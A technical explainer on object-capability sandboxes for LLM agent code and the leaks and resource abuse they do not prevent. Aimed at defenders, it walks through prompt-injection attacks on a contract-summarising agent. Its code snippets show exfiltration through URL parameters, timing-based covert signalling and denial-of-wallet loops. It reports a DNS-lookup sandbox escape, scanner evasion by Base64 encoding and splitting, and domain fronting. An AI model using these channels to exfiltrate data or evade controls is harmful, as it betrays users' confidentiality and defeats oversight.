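# Information leaks and resource use that object capabilities do not limit in agent code

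## What an object-capability runtime controls and what it leaves open

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource, such as a file or a network service, and permits its use. In an object-capability runtime, a program can act on the world outside it only through the references it holds. Developers have begun to build such runtimes for agent code, meaning programs that a language-model agent writes and a computer runs for it. The host is the trusted software that runs agent code, grants its capabilities and enforces limits on it.

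The host treats agent code as untrusted because an agent can make mistakes or follow hostile instructions planted in a document or web page (prompt injection). Capabilities strictly limit which files, machines and tools the code can reach. They do not limit what information the code sends through the tools it is allowed to use, what an observer can learn from its timing, or how much processor time, memory and money it uses.

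### References as permission

The capability idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain it with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two strings to `cp`, which must open the files itself. The user could have typed any file name, so `cp` needs access to everything the user can read or write. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to open files. `cat` needs no other access. An ordinary Unix system still runs `cat` with the user's full powers, while an object-capability system gives it only the handles.

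In the general object-capability model, objects interact only by sending messages along references, and a message can carry further references. An object can gain access to something only if its creator supplies a reference at the start, it creates the thing itself, or another object that already holds a reference passes it on. Miller and Shapiro put the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no path of references between them stay unconnected, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. The rule holds only if the language provides no way to bypass it. C++ does not meet this condition because a program can turn an integer into a pointer, and ordinary Java does not because objects can communicate through mutable global variables.

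Suppose an agent's task is to report what has changed in a folder of confidential contracts. Its code reads the folder, compares the documents, calls a language model for a summary and writes the summary to one file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show how a type system can track confidential data. If the code may also fetch pages from one approved host, such as a legal reference site, it needs four capabilities: `contracts`, `summarise`, `report` and `site`.

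*Hardened JavaScript*, a restricted mode of JavaScript, gives a compact way to grant object capabilities. Its `lockdown` function freezes the built-in objects that all programs share, so no program can tamper with them. `harden` does the same for objects the host gives to programs. A `Compartment` runs a program with its own set of global names, containing a few safe built-ins and whatever the host adds.

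```js
// The host
lockdown();
const c = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ contracts, summarise, report, site }),
  __options__: true,
});
c.evaluate(agentCode);

// The agent code
const text = contracts.read('lease.txt'); // works: the host granted the folder
report.write(summarise(text));            // works: the host granted both objects
fetch(someOtherSite);                     // fails: the compartment has no fetch
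process.env.API_KEY;                      // fails: it has no process object
Date.now();                               // fails: lockdown disables the clock
```

The code in this program cannot contact another site because it has no object through which to do so, not because a rule forbids it. Cloudflare built its agent sandbox the same way. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes a runtime in which the general network functions throw errors and the code reaches services only through live objects called bindings. The host keeps the access keys for those services and adds them to each outgoing request, so the agent code never has a key to leak. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, presents a later version in which the host passes in a single chat-room object and switches off internet access with one setting.

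Some writing on agents uses the word "capability" more loosely. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a capability pairs a type of effect, such as writing a file, with a condition on its arguments, such as a path inside `src/`. The harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, stores these pairs as permission rules and checks each proposed call against them. The model never holds a capability, and its calls can name anything. With an object capability, the reference the code holds is itself the permission, so the code can't make a call on an object it has no reference to.

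### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

An object-capability runtime protects integrity much better than availability or confidentiality. Miller distinguishes these three properties in *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity*. Integrity means that no bad things happen, so Bob cannot steal Alice's money. Availability means that good things continue to happen, so Bob cannot stop Alice from spending her money, for example by using up the memory her program needs. Confidentiality means that nobody can infer information they are not supposed to know, such as Alice's balance.

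Object capabilities protect integrity well because every effect requires a reference, and the runtime controls how references spread. Information leaks do not weaken this protection, since a JavaScript program that learns exactly how objects are laid out in memory still cannot forge a reference to one. Miller gives the Ethereum blockchain as a larger example. All computation there is public and programs can keep no secrets, yet hostile participants cannot make them misbehave. A correct program also acts only on information it receives through channels its language defines, so one can reason about its effects without knowing its timing.

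The guarantee depends on a correct runtime and correct host objects. *CVE-2025-32792*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in the library that implements Hardened JavaScript. The bug exposed certain variables at the top level of a web page to third-party code, and version 1.12.0 fixed it. Host objects can fail too. For example, the `contracts.read` method above takes a file name, and a name inside the folder may be a link to a file outside it. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents, built to close gaps between the name that a check approves and the object that a later step uses. Commey then found eight flaws in that sandbox, seven of which were gaps of this kind.

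The object-capability model does not cover availability. Miller and Shapiro leave concurrency control and storage management out of their definition because capability systems differ on them, and the rules about references do not limit how much computation code can use. An infinite loop in one object stops every other object in the same thread. In Miller's account, the smallest unit that a system can defend is a thread that shares nothing with other threads, such as a separate process. This separation keeps other processes running, but the looping process continues to consume resources until something else stops it. Metering does this by counting what code uses and halting it at a limit.

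Object capabilities do not keep the text that agent code reads confidential. A capability controls access to an object, such as a contract, but the text inside the contract is data, which the object-capability model does not restrict. Miller and Shapiro call access to data "knowledge limited rather than permission limited": a program that can work out a number has the number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key. Agent code cannot turn the `contracts` object into a string and post it to a stranger, but it can send text it has read through any object it holds that accepts strings. Restricting the text itself requires information-flow control, a set of rules that track data through a computation and limit where the data, and anything derived from it, may go.

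Data can also leave by routes that no object represents. Miller sorts possible channels by whether the language specification defines them as carrying information and by what the sender intends.

| Channel | Does the specification say it carries information? | What the sender intends | In the contract task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | To do the job | The code writes the summary to the report file |
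| Subliminal | Yes | To hide a message inside legitimate traffic | The code spells out a price in the addresses of pages it requests |
| Side | No | Nothing; the leak is an accident | A comparison takes longer when two contracts differ more |
| Covert | No | To signal | The code pauses before a request if a contract contains a certain clause |

Intentional and subliminal channels are both overt, since the specification provides for them. Overt channels include file writes and messages, but not processor load or timing. Only intentional channels help programs work together, and the other kinds are risks to reduce.

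Complete protection is equally hard to achieve against side channels, which leak information by accident, and covert channels, which a program uses to signal deliberately, because any channel that can be used one way can also be used the other. It is easier, though, to make accidental leaks rare than to hinder a deliberate sender. For agent code, it is safer to assume a deliberate sender, because a successful prompt injection turns a careless program into one that an attacker has in effect written.

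Capability designers have acknowledged this limit. Miller and Shapiro show how a customer can run a stranger's program without letting it send information back to its maker, a version of what Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973. In a footnote, they restrict the result to overt channels, explaining that their paper examines models and not implementations.

### Attacks on the contract task

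Suppose one of the contracts contains a paragraph that tells the agent to mail the whole folder to an outsider and delete the originals, and the agent obeys. Its code has no reference to a mail server or to the outsider's machine. The `contracts` object lets the code read files but not delete them. The user's login keys are in another directory, and the key for the language-model service stays with the host. However persuasive the paragraph is, each part of the attack fails because the code holds no object that can carry it out. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime designed on the assumption that the hijack succeeds and the model does whatever the hostile text says, so that only the grant determines what the agent can do.

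A list of references does not show everything the code can cause. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers the objects a program can use directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other objects. The contract code has no permission to contact the company that runs the language model, but it has the authority to send that company text because `summarise` does so on its behalf. Whoever grants a capability therefore has to know what the object it refers to can do.

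Commey's tests give some idea of how much strict confinement helps. Commey's sandbox forces every file access, program start and network request through a trusted broker. It is an operating-system design, not an object-capability language, but it confines code to specific objects in a similar way. Of 74 scripted attacks, 66 succeeded against a simple list of permitted tools, and 56 succeeded against the same list with a conventional sandbox around commands. Commey's design let 2 succeed and held 14 for a human reviewer. The attacks ran against one prototype on one operating system, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other runtimes, but the kind of failure should. In both successful attacks, the code sent a secret to a destination that the policy allowed.

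In the contract task, an attack of that sort takes one line. Signalling by duration and exhausting resources take little more (each call here waits for its reply):

```js
// Send contract text to the approved host
site.get('/search?q=' + encodeURIComponent(text));

// Signal one bit by the gap between two harmless requests
site.get('/news');
if (text.includes('exclusive')) for (let i = 0; i < 1e10; i++);
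site.get('/news');

// Spend until a limit or a bill stops it
while (true) summarise(text);
```

The search request uses `site` exactly as the host granted it. But every fetch sends out an address, and the address can contain a clause of a contract. Whoever runs the approved site, or can read its logs, receives the clause. Scanning outgoing requests for secrets helps only a little. Commey's broker searched for the standard formats of access keys, and the two attacks got past it by re-encoding the key in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, and by splitting it across two requests. Contract prose has no standard format to search for. Eisenach and colleagues make the general point that "Bounded authority is not secrecy", and give the example of an agent that reads a key, saves it in one of its own files and then publishes that file with full permission.

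The two news requests contain no contract text, but the site's operator sees both visits to the public page, and the gap between them reveals whether the word "exclusive" appears in the lease. More visits can carry more information. A nine-digit price fits into 30 bits, so at one bit per gap, 31 visits would be enough if the network added no noise. The code's compartment has no clock, but that does not prevent the leak, because the code only has to waste time and the operator can measure the gap with a clock of their own. Type-checking the code does not prevent it either. Odersky and colleagues' system blocks every direct route for classified text, but they list timing and termination among the channels it does not cover.

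The loop at the end leaks nothing new, since the language model was going to read the contracts anyway, but every pass costs money. A `while (true) {}` would occupy the processor instead, and a loop that keeps adding to a list would fill the memory. *Hardened JavaScript* documents the same weakness in its compartments, where any program can enter an infinite loop and stop the rest, and recommends combining them with separate processes. In L3M, an agent session without a limit on model calls is "bounded only by the provider's bill". Provoking such spending on purpose is called a denial-of-wallet attack, but a buggy retry loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

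### Programs in place of single tool calls

All three attacks are harder for an agent that cannot write programs. In the older arrangement, still the most common in deployed systems, the model emits each tool call as a small JSON message, and the harness runs it and returns the result before the model chooses the next step. The calls contain no loops, the harness can inspect each one, and the model has little control over the time between them.

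Developers are moving from JSON tool calls to programs, which do the work better and use fewer tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one favourable example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025), code cut the text a model had to process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 models and found that writing Python matched or beat JSON calls in 11 of them. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so the study tested whether models can express the right calls, not what happens when real services respond. In a measurement directly relevant to resource use, Claude Sonnet 5 began to lose JSON calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, while a script still issued all 100.

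OpenAI now offers the method as a standard feature called *Programmatic Tool Calling*. The model writes JavaScript with loops, conditions and parallel calls, and a fresh runtime executes it with no direct network access and no general file system. The program can reach outside systems only through the tools that the developer has enabled. Anthropic acknowledges that running agent-generated code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls do not. Anthropic also lists a privacy benefit, which is that intermediate results stay in the execution environment unless the code returns them, so private data can be kept from the model. But this also lets a ten-line script read every contract, encode what it finds and spread it over a hundred page requests before the model, or a person watching the conversation, sees any output.

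## Listing every way the code can signal or consume

Before choosing defences, a runtime designer needs a list of the effects that agent code can still cause once the host has granted its capabilities. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives such a list for the case where a customer must stop somebody else's program, the service, from passing private data to the service's owner. In the contract task, the user is the customer, the agent code is the service, and whoever planted the hostile paragraph is the owner.

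### Lampson's seven leaks

Lampson assumed that access control already worked, so the service could read and change only what the customer had granted. He still found seven ways the service could leak information, which he numbered from 0 to 6.

| No. | How the service leaks | A counterpart in the contract task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It remembers the data until its owner calls it | The code keeps a clause in a variable that survives into another user's run |
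| 1 | It writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | The code writes the report to a folder that outsiders can open |
| 2 | It creates a temporary file and lets its owner read it before the job ends | The code puts text in a scratch folder that other tasks can read |
| 3 | It sends a message to a process that its owner controls | The code puts a clause in the address of a page request |
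| 4 | It encodes data in the bill | The code varies the number of tokens it uses |
| 5 | It signals through file locks | The code opens a contract that an outsider's program is trying to save |
| 6 | It changes the load on the system | The code runs a loop while another program measures its own speed |

An object-capability runtime blocks leaks 1, 2 and 3 unless the host grants an object that reaches the outsider, as `site` does. Starting each run in a compartment that holds nothing from earlier runs prevents leak 0. The other leaks are harder to spot because the service needs only permissions that look harmless.

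The file-lock leak relies on a common rule that stops one program from opening a file for writing while another is reading it. An open file can then stand for true and a closed file for false. A program reads the value by trying to open the file, and if the attempt fails, the other program has it open. In modern notation, Lampson's three procedures look like this:

```js
// tryOpen returns false if another program has the file open
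function setTrue(file)  { while (!tryOpen(file)) {} }
function setFalse(file) { close(file); }
function value(file) {
  if (!tryOpen(file)) return true;
  close(file);
  return false;
}
```

Two programs running at the same time can use three files, `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`, to pass a stream of bits. For each bit:

1. The sender sets `data` to the bit and `sendclock` to true.
2. The receiver, which has been testing `sendclock`, finds it true, reads `data` and sets `receiveclock` to true.
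3. The sender finds `receiveclock` true and sets `sendclock` to false.
4. The receiver finds `sendclock` false and sets `receiveclock` to false. The sender can now start on the next bit.

The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write, so a program with a read-only capability can still send data out. In the contract task, `contracts` would provide this channel if the host locked each file during a read and an outsider's program could save to the folder. Lampson's remedy is to switch the confined program to a copy of the file when someone else wants to write to it, so that a lock never blocks the writer.

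A service that calculates its own bill can leak data by encoding it in the amount, because the service's owner must receive a copy of the bill. For example, if the bill can be any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $20.23, it has 1,024 possible amounts, enough to encode 10 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. If the owner also pays for the computing time, the amount of time used can leak information too, and Lampson avoided this by making the customer pay. Agent code produces a similar bill whenever someone outside the task can see how many tokens the code used.

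System load is a noisier signal because other programs also affect it. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on the system, however small, though the data rate may be very low.

### Confinement rules and what they cost

Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system stores that the service can change and an outsider can read, including files, messages and file locks. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, carry information that the owner ought to receive. Covert channels, such as system load, were not intended for communication. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now count the misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding and call both storage and timing channels covert, so a file lock is now considered a covert channel.

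The simplest way to confine a program that keeps no memory between calls is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even opening a file means calling the operating system. The rule would also prevent the contract code from using any of the four objects that the host grants.

His next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the customer either trusts that program or confines it too. The host cannot confine a language model that runs on a provider's computers, so the user has to trust the provider. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' outside effects, treats the connection to the model provider as internal and explicitly assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Running the model inside the isolated environment would make this assumption unnecessary.

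Trusted programs can still carry signals for the service, so Lampson added two more rules. Masking requires the caller to determine everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels. The caller works out the bill from published specifications, and the service can refuse the job. Enforcement requires the operating system to make the service's behaviour match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. In the contract task, the host would have to decide which pages to fetch and when, regardless of what the contracts contain.

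Enforcement can take a lot of resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage but limit each covert channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a limit may not reduce the harm when the sender is an AI agent. An agent can work out which fact in a record would do the most damage, such as whether a company plans to leave its building, and send the answer in one bit. An ordinary program has no reason to single out that fact. Reducing capacity still helps when the harm depends on many bits, as when an attacker wants the full text of a contract. It therefore helps to note, beside each channel in an inventory, the smallest secret that would do serious damage if leaked.

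### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Proving that access control works does not reveal these channels. Millen had just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied its access-control model when the kernel's designer explained how a program handling secrets could leak them. The program could use up the disk quota, and a less privileged program could detect this.

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, is a more systematic way to search. The US National Computer Security Center described it in its 1993 guide to covert channels. The analyst lists the attributes of every shared resource, such as a file's size, and the operations that programs can perform. For each attribute and operation, the analyst writes R in the matrix if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. The analyst then looks for an attribute that one program can modify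 and another can read, even though the security policy forbids the first to send information to the second.

A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) applies the method to files. The attributes are existence, owner, label and size, and the operations are read, write, delete and create. Creating a file modifies its existence and also reads it, because the operation fails if the file already exists. A program with access to secrets can therefore send one bit by either creating a file or not. A program without that access then tries to create the same file and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. The two programs also need to take turns, which they can coordinate using more files.

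The next matrix covers the contract task, assuming that other programs run on the same computer, several tasks share one token budget, and the host logs error messages. The receivers are outside the runtime, so the last column names them instead of listing their operations. "Compute" means running a loop or filling a list.

| Shared attribute | `report.write` | `site.get` | `summarise` | Compute | Outside reader |
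|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output file: text and length | M | – | – | – | Anyone who can open the report |
| Approved host: addresses in its log | – | M | – | – | The site's operator |
| Approved host: arrival times in its log | M | M | M | M | The site's operator |
| Model service: prompts it receives | – | – | M | – | The model provider |
| Processor: load | M | M | M | M | Other programs on the computer |
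| Memory: amount free | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | Other programs on the computer |
| Token budget: amount left | – | – | R, M | – | Other tasks on the same budget |
| Error messages: text and number | M | M | M | M | Anyone who can read the host's log |

At least one operation modifies each attribute, and someone outside can read it, but that does not always make it a leak. Kemmerer's method marks a channel as legal if the policy already lets the two sides communicate. The report is legal if its readers are entitled to see the contracts, and the prompts are legal if the user has agreed to share the contracts with the provider. The site's operator is not entitled to see them. Every operation affects arrival times because it takes time and so delays the next page request, which means that banning loops would not close that channel.

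The R entries show information coming into the agent code. If another task uses up the shared token budget, the next call to `summarise` fails, and the failure reveals something about that task to the agent code. This matters if the other task handles secrets and the agent code has a way to send them out.

Kemmerer's method also traces indirect reads. Suppose `summarise` fails for lack of tokens and the host logs the reason. Someone who can read the log but not the budget now knows the state of the budget, so the analyst adds that person to the budget's readers.

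A matrix can still miss attributes if its rows are too broad. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for agents and lists four signals that remain after the design bans raw data streams: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether the code makes a call at all, and which of several acceptable wordings it uses. If the host let the contract code fetch only ten fixed pages, the code could no longer put a clause in an address, but it could still signal by choosing which page to fetch, or by fetching none.

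### Storage and timing channels

Specialists usually divide covert channels into storage and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program writes a value, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program's use of a resource changes the response time that another observes. The disk-arm channel, a well-known example, fits both descriptions.

In the version taught at UC Davis, two virtual machines share a disk. One holds secrets and the other receives them. The disk's arm keeps moving in one direction until no requests remain ahead of it, then turns back.

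1. The receiver reads a block at position 150, which leaves the arm there.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads position 140, so the arm moves down. To send a 0, it reads position 162, so the arm moves up.
3. The receiver asks for positions 139 and 161 together. If the arm is at 140 and moving down, 139 arrives first. If it is at 162, 161 arrives first.

The receiver needs only the order of the replies, not a clock, so this is a storage channel by the usual definition. But the receiver could instead time the two reads, which would make the same arm movement a timing channel. The lecture resolves this by treating the order of events as a kind of clock. *The Rainbow Books* acknowledge no fundamental theoretical difference between the two categories but keep them for consistency with earlier US government criteria.

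Wray (1992) proposed a model in which a channel can be both a storage channel and a timing channel, along with a method for finding every channel that involves timing. Wray argued that this method and Kemmerer's could together find all the channels in a system. An inventory for agent code does not need to classify each channel, but it must record the order of events as well as their duration. Hardened JavaScript denies code access to a clock, but code that starts two calls at once can still see which one finishes first.

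### How an inventory fails

Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Kemmerer's matrix does not solve this problem, because the analyst still has to know which resources programs share and which operations affect them.

In March 2026, a cloud service for running agent code provided an example of a missing resource. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers at Phantom Labs found that the service's sandbox mode blocked ordinary network connections but still allowed domain name lookups. A lookup can carry data because the system passes the name to a server controlled by the domain's owner. The researchers planted instructions in a data file, and the agent then wrote code that used lookups to receive commands and send back the contents of stored files.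 Throughout the attack, the environment reported that network access was off. AWS, which runs the service, at first called the behaviour intentional and changed the documentation instead of the software. It now describes the mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services".

Analysts also miss operations, especially when they work from manuals. *The Rainbow Books* compare a matrix built from the reference manuals for Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of its source code. The analyst using the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

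An inventory may also cover only part of the agent. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the built-in sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, confines shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules, so a complete list of what shell commands can do would leave out what those tools can do.

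Even a correct inventory goes out of date when the interface changes. In Unix, a program cannot remove a directory that contains files, so on a system with security levels, a program without access to secrets can try to remove a directory and learn from the error whether it contains secret files. The older Multics system removed the directory and its contents together, so the attempt revealed nothing. A new error message in an agent's tool can open a channel in the same way.

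Searching more aggressively can produce many false alarms. One automated tool reported 117 forbidden flows in a twenty-line program, and only one was real. A suspected channel is real only if the analyst can describe a sequence of operations that sends a bit through it.

A missing resource limit usually shows up as a slower program or a higher bill, but an information channel missing from the inventory usually goes unnoticed. Lampson observed that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while one that leaks generally leaves no sign. The host's own reports help little if they cover only the channels its designers thought of. Recording traffic and resource use from outside the sandbox, and comparing the results with the inventory, gives an independent check. In the AWS case, such a recording would have shown the lookups.

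### Matching effects to mechanisms

Once the list exists, each effect needs a mechanism that acts on it directly. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks capabilities, resource budgets and information flow separately, and an operation that sends data out must pass all three checks. Code with tokens left may still lack permission to call a service, and even with that permission it may not be allowed to send the service every document. Zhang also notes that these checks cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding the data later.

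A grant's limits depend on how the host implements it. The network proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the requested site but does not examine encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code may therefore reach unapproved sites through domain fronting, in which a connection names an approved site openly and a different one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the model provider whether or not a sandbox is in use.

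Resource use needs its own entries too. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

| Effect | What the capability limits | What it leaves open | Mechanism needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the output file | Which file the code can write | Confidential text in the file, and the file's length | Information-flow control; output limits if some readers may not see the contracts |
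| Contacting the approved host | Which host the code can reach | Text in addresses, the choice of pages, and the number and timing of requests | Separation of `contracts` from `site`; otherwise information-flow control, output limits and timing defences |
| Calling the model service | Which service the code can call, without revealing the access key | Everything in the prompt, and what the provider does with it | Information-flow control and a trusted provider, or a model inside the isolated environment |
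| Using the processor | Nothing, since a loop needs no reference | Endless computation, and load that other programs can measure | Metering; timing defences |
| Using memory | Nothing, since code can create its own objects | Exhaustion, and signals through the amount left | Metering, with a separate allowance for each task |
| Spending the token budget | Which code can make paid calls | The number and size of calls, and signals through a shared balance | Metering before each call, with a separate budget for each task |
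| Producing error messages | Which objects the code can call | The wording, number and presence of errors | Fixed messages, information-flow control and restricted access to logs |

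## Keeping secrets and outlets apart by arranging capabilities

A host can prevent many leaks just by choosing which program holds which capability. A program can leak a secret only if it has both the secret and an outlet, which is any object that carries information to someone not entitled to that secret. In the contract task, `contracts` provides the secrets and `site` is an outlet. The attack that hides a clause in a page address works because one program holds both capabilities.

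Dividing the task between two programs helps only if neither can pass its capabilities to the other and neither starts with a connection the host does not know about. Researchers disagreed for about twenty years over whether capability systems could stop programs from passing capabilities on.

### The *-property and Boebert's attack

Systems with several levels of secrecy often follow two rules from the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s. The simple security property lets a program read only at or below its own level. The *-property ("star property") lets it write only at or above that level. Together, they allow information to move up in secrecy but never down. In the contract task, the contracts are at the high level and the public site is at the low level. The program that reads the contracts may also receive text from web pages, but it may not send anything to the site.

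In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine cannot enforce the *-property. By "unmodified" he meant that capabilities alone control access to storage, and that each one combines a reference to a piece of memory with a mode, such as read or write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reconstruct his example, which has one program and one memory segment at each level. A trusted part of the system grants capabilities that follow both rules:

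| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Low program | Read, write | Write |
| High program | Read | Read, write |

The two programs then cooperate to break the *-property:

1. The low program takes its capability to write to the low segment and stores it in that same segment.
2. The high program reads the low segment, as the rules allow, and so obtains the capability.
3. The high program reads a secret from the high segment and writes it to the low segment, where the low program can read it.

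An ordinary JavaScript call creates the same opening, because its arguments can be objects as well as strings. If the program that fetches pages can call even one function in the program that reads contracts, it can pass it `site`. The host should assume that the two programs will cooperate, since one attacker may have planted instructions in both a web page and a contract.

### Separating data from capabilities

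Boebert's attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems treat reading or writing a capability as a different operation from reading or writing data. Such a system can let the low program write only data to the high segment and let the high program read only data from the low one. The low program can still send text up, but no capability can move between levels, so the high program never obtains a way to write to the low segment.

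Boebert's conclusion holds for systems that cannot make this distinction. In a password capability system, a capability is a string of bits, and anyone who learns the string can use it. Access keys for many web services work the same way, so the host should keep them out of agent code, as Cloudflare's host does.

Miller and colleagues argue that the separated system still fits Boebert's definition of "unmodified", because capabilities remain its only form of access control. Miller and Shapiro quote Boebert's 2003 description of the original paper as "no more than an offhand remark". Boebert pointed instead to a 1987 paper by Kain and Landwehr, but Miller and Shapiro found that it supported the claim only by citing and summarising Boebert.

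Separation can also take the form of a trusted one-way relay, which Miller and Shapiro call a data diode. One program holds an object that can only write to the relay, and the other holds an object that can only read from it. Their version carries whole numbers. This JavaScript version carries text:

```js
function makeRelay() {
  let latest = '';
  const input = harden({
    write(text) {
      if (typeof text !== 'string') throw new TypeError('text only');
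      latest = text;
    },
  });
  const output = harden({ read() { return latest; } });
  return harden({ input, output });
}
```

The type check stops Boebert's attack. Without it, the low program could write `site` into the relay and the high program could read it out. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that a diagram of the references would seem to support Boebert, because both programs connect to the relay and an object in that position could introduce them to each other. A reader has to check the relay's code to see that it does not introduce them.

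The relay is therefore part of the trusted software, and small changes can break it. The low program cannot tell whether the high program has read a message, so a new message may overwrite an unread one. A queue would avoid that loss, but if it reported when it was full, the high program could signal to the low program by choosing when to empty it. Toby Murray's 2010 thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, shows how to check such small trusted objects automatically with a model checker, a tool that searches all the states a system can reach. The method can find flaws that appear only when programs call an object at the same time, or when an object calls itself through another one.

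Both replies to Boebert cover only overt channels, so the high program could still signal to the low one through timing. In an October 2005 mailing-list discussion of confinement, Shapiro concluded that a system can fully confine capabilities but not data. His reason was that the receiver has no operation that turns a signal into a reference, so a covert channel can carry the text of a contract but not the capability `site`.

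### Checking a program at creation

A relay controls what passes between two programs only if they have no other connection, so the host has to know every reference a program holds when it starts. Miller and Shapiro compare the problem to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The customer can safely type in private figures because no wires come out of the box. In the software version, the manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer supplies every reference the new program starts with. A calculation service already running on the manufacturer's website is not known to be safe for private figures, because the customer cannot see what it connects to.

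Agent code usually arrives as text, which cannot contain references. Apart from the safe built-ins, the code therefore starts with only what the host passes to the new compartment in the `globals` list. Packaged tools are harder to check because they may arrive with their own connections, as `summarise` does.

EROS, a capability operating system that Jonathan Shapiro helped to develop, can check programs that come with capabilities already installed. A trusted system program called a constructor creates each new process. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, describes the procedure:

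1. The developer's tools obtain an empty constructor and install the capabilities that every new copy of the program should receive.
2. They seal the constructor, after which nobody can add more.
3. Before running the program, a user asks the constructor whether a new copy would hold any capability to the outside world that the user had not provided.
4. If the answer is no, the user supplies storage and processor time, along with any other capabilities the program needs, and the constructor creates the process.

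The developer cannot falsify the answer because the constructor belongs to the operating system. The user can confirm that a constructor is genuine by checking it with the metaconstructor, the system program that makes all constructors. An attacker could defeat this check only by getting the user's software to accept both a fake constructor and a fake metaconstructor.

The check permits some installed capabilities, such as those that give only read access. Ordinary read-only access is not strict enough, because a program might read a folder, find in it a capability to write to a file, and use that. UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) explains that "weak" capabilities in EROS close this gap, because any capability that a program obtains through a weak one is also weak and read-only. Only objects that the kernel implements can qualify as fully read-only. A capability to send messages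 to another process does not qualify, since that process might record what it receives. By this standard, `contracts` would count as a possible outlet if a developer had installed it, because every call sends a file name to host code.

In another message in the 2005 discussion, Shapiro reported that the EROS command shell ran this check all the time, and that one check covered everything the new program later started. Most other programs ran it only in special cases, such as before executing untrusted code. He thought the check mainly benefited system design, because programmers who expect it divide their software into parts that can pass it. He also thought developers would not keep to such a structure unless the system checked it.

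### What the EROS proof covers

Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber proved in 2000 that the EROS test for confinement is correct. Miller and colleagues state a more general result, that any capability system that controls data transfer and capability transfer independently can enforce both confinement and the *-property. An agent runtime may not meet this condition. For example, a JavaScript host that lets programs at different levels call each other's functions directly does not control the two independently.

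The proof concerns the algorithm. Shapiro described separate work that used model checking to confirm that the code matched the formal model, and he accepted that bugs were still possible. The proof also does not cover covert channels or the capabilities that the user supplies. A program that receives both `contracts` and `site` from its user can pass the EROS test and still send a contract to the site, because the user approved both capabilities.

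Later proofs for seL4, another capability-based kernel, go further. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* gives a machine-checked proof that extends to the kernel's C code. The proof includes authority confinement, which means that no program can pass authority to another without explicit permission. A later paper, *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proves that the kernel also prevents information leaks through storage channels. That proof does not cover fine-grained hardware timing, and the paper argues that timing leaks cannot be completely eliminated on ordinary modern hardware.

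### Splitting the contract task

Suppose the report needs background from a few fixed pages on the legal site. The host can give `site` to a fetcher and `contracts` to a reader, with a relay that carries page text from the fetcher to the reader:

```js
const relay = makeRelay();

const fetcher = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ site, pages: relay.input }),
  __options__: true,
});
const reader = new Compartment({
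  globals: harden({ contracts, summarise, report, pages: relay.output }),
  __options__: true,
});

fetcher.evaluate(fetchCode);
reader.evaluate(reportCode);
```

The line that put contract text in a search address now fails in both programs, because the reader has no `site` and the fetcher has no contract text. The reader can still send text to the model provider and to anyone who can open the report. A hostile web page can also reach the reader and distort the report, because the *-property protects secrecy but not accuracy.

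The model that writes the two programs can undo the split. If its conversation includes a contract, or an error message that quotes one, it can copy a clause into `fetchCode` as an ordinary string. The host should get the fetcher's code before any contract text enters the conversation, or get it from a separate agent that never receives that text.

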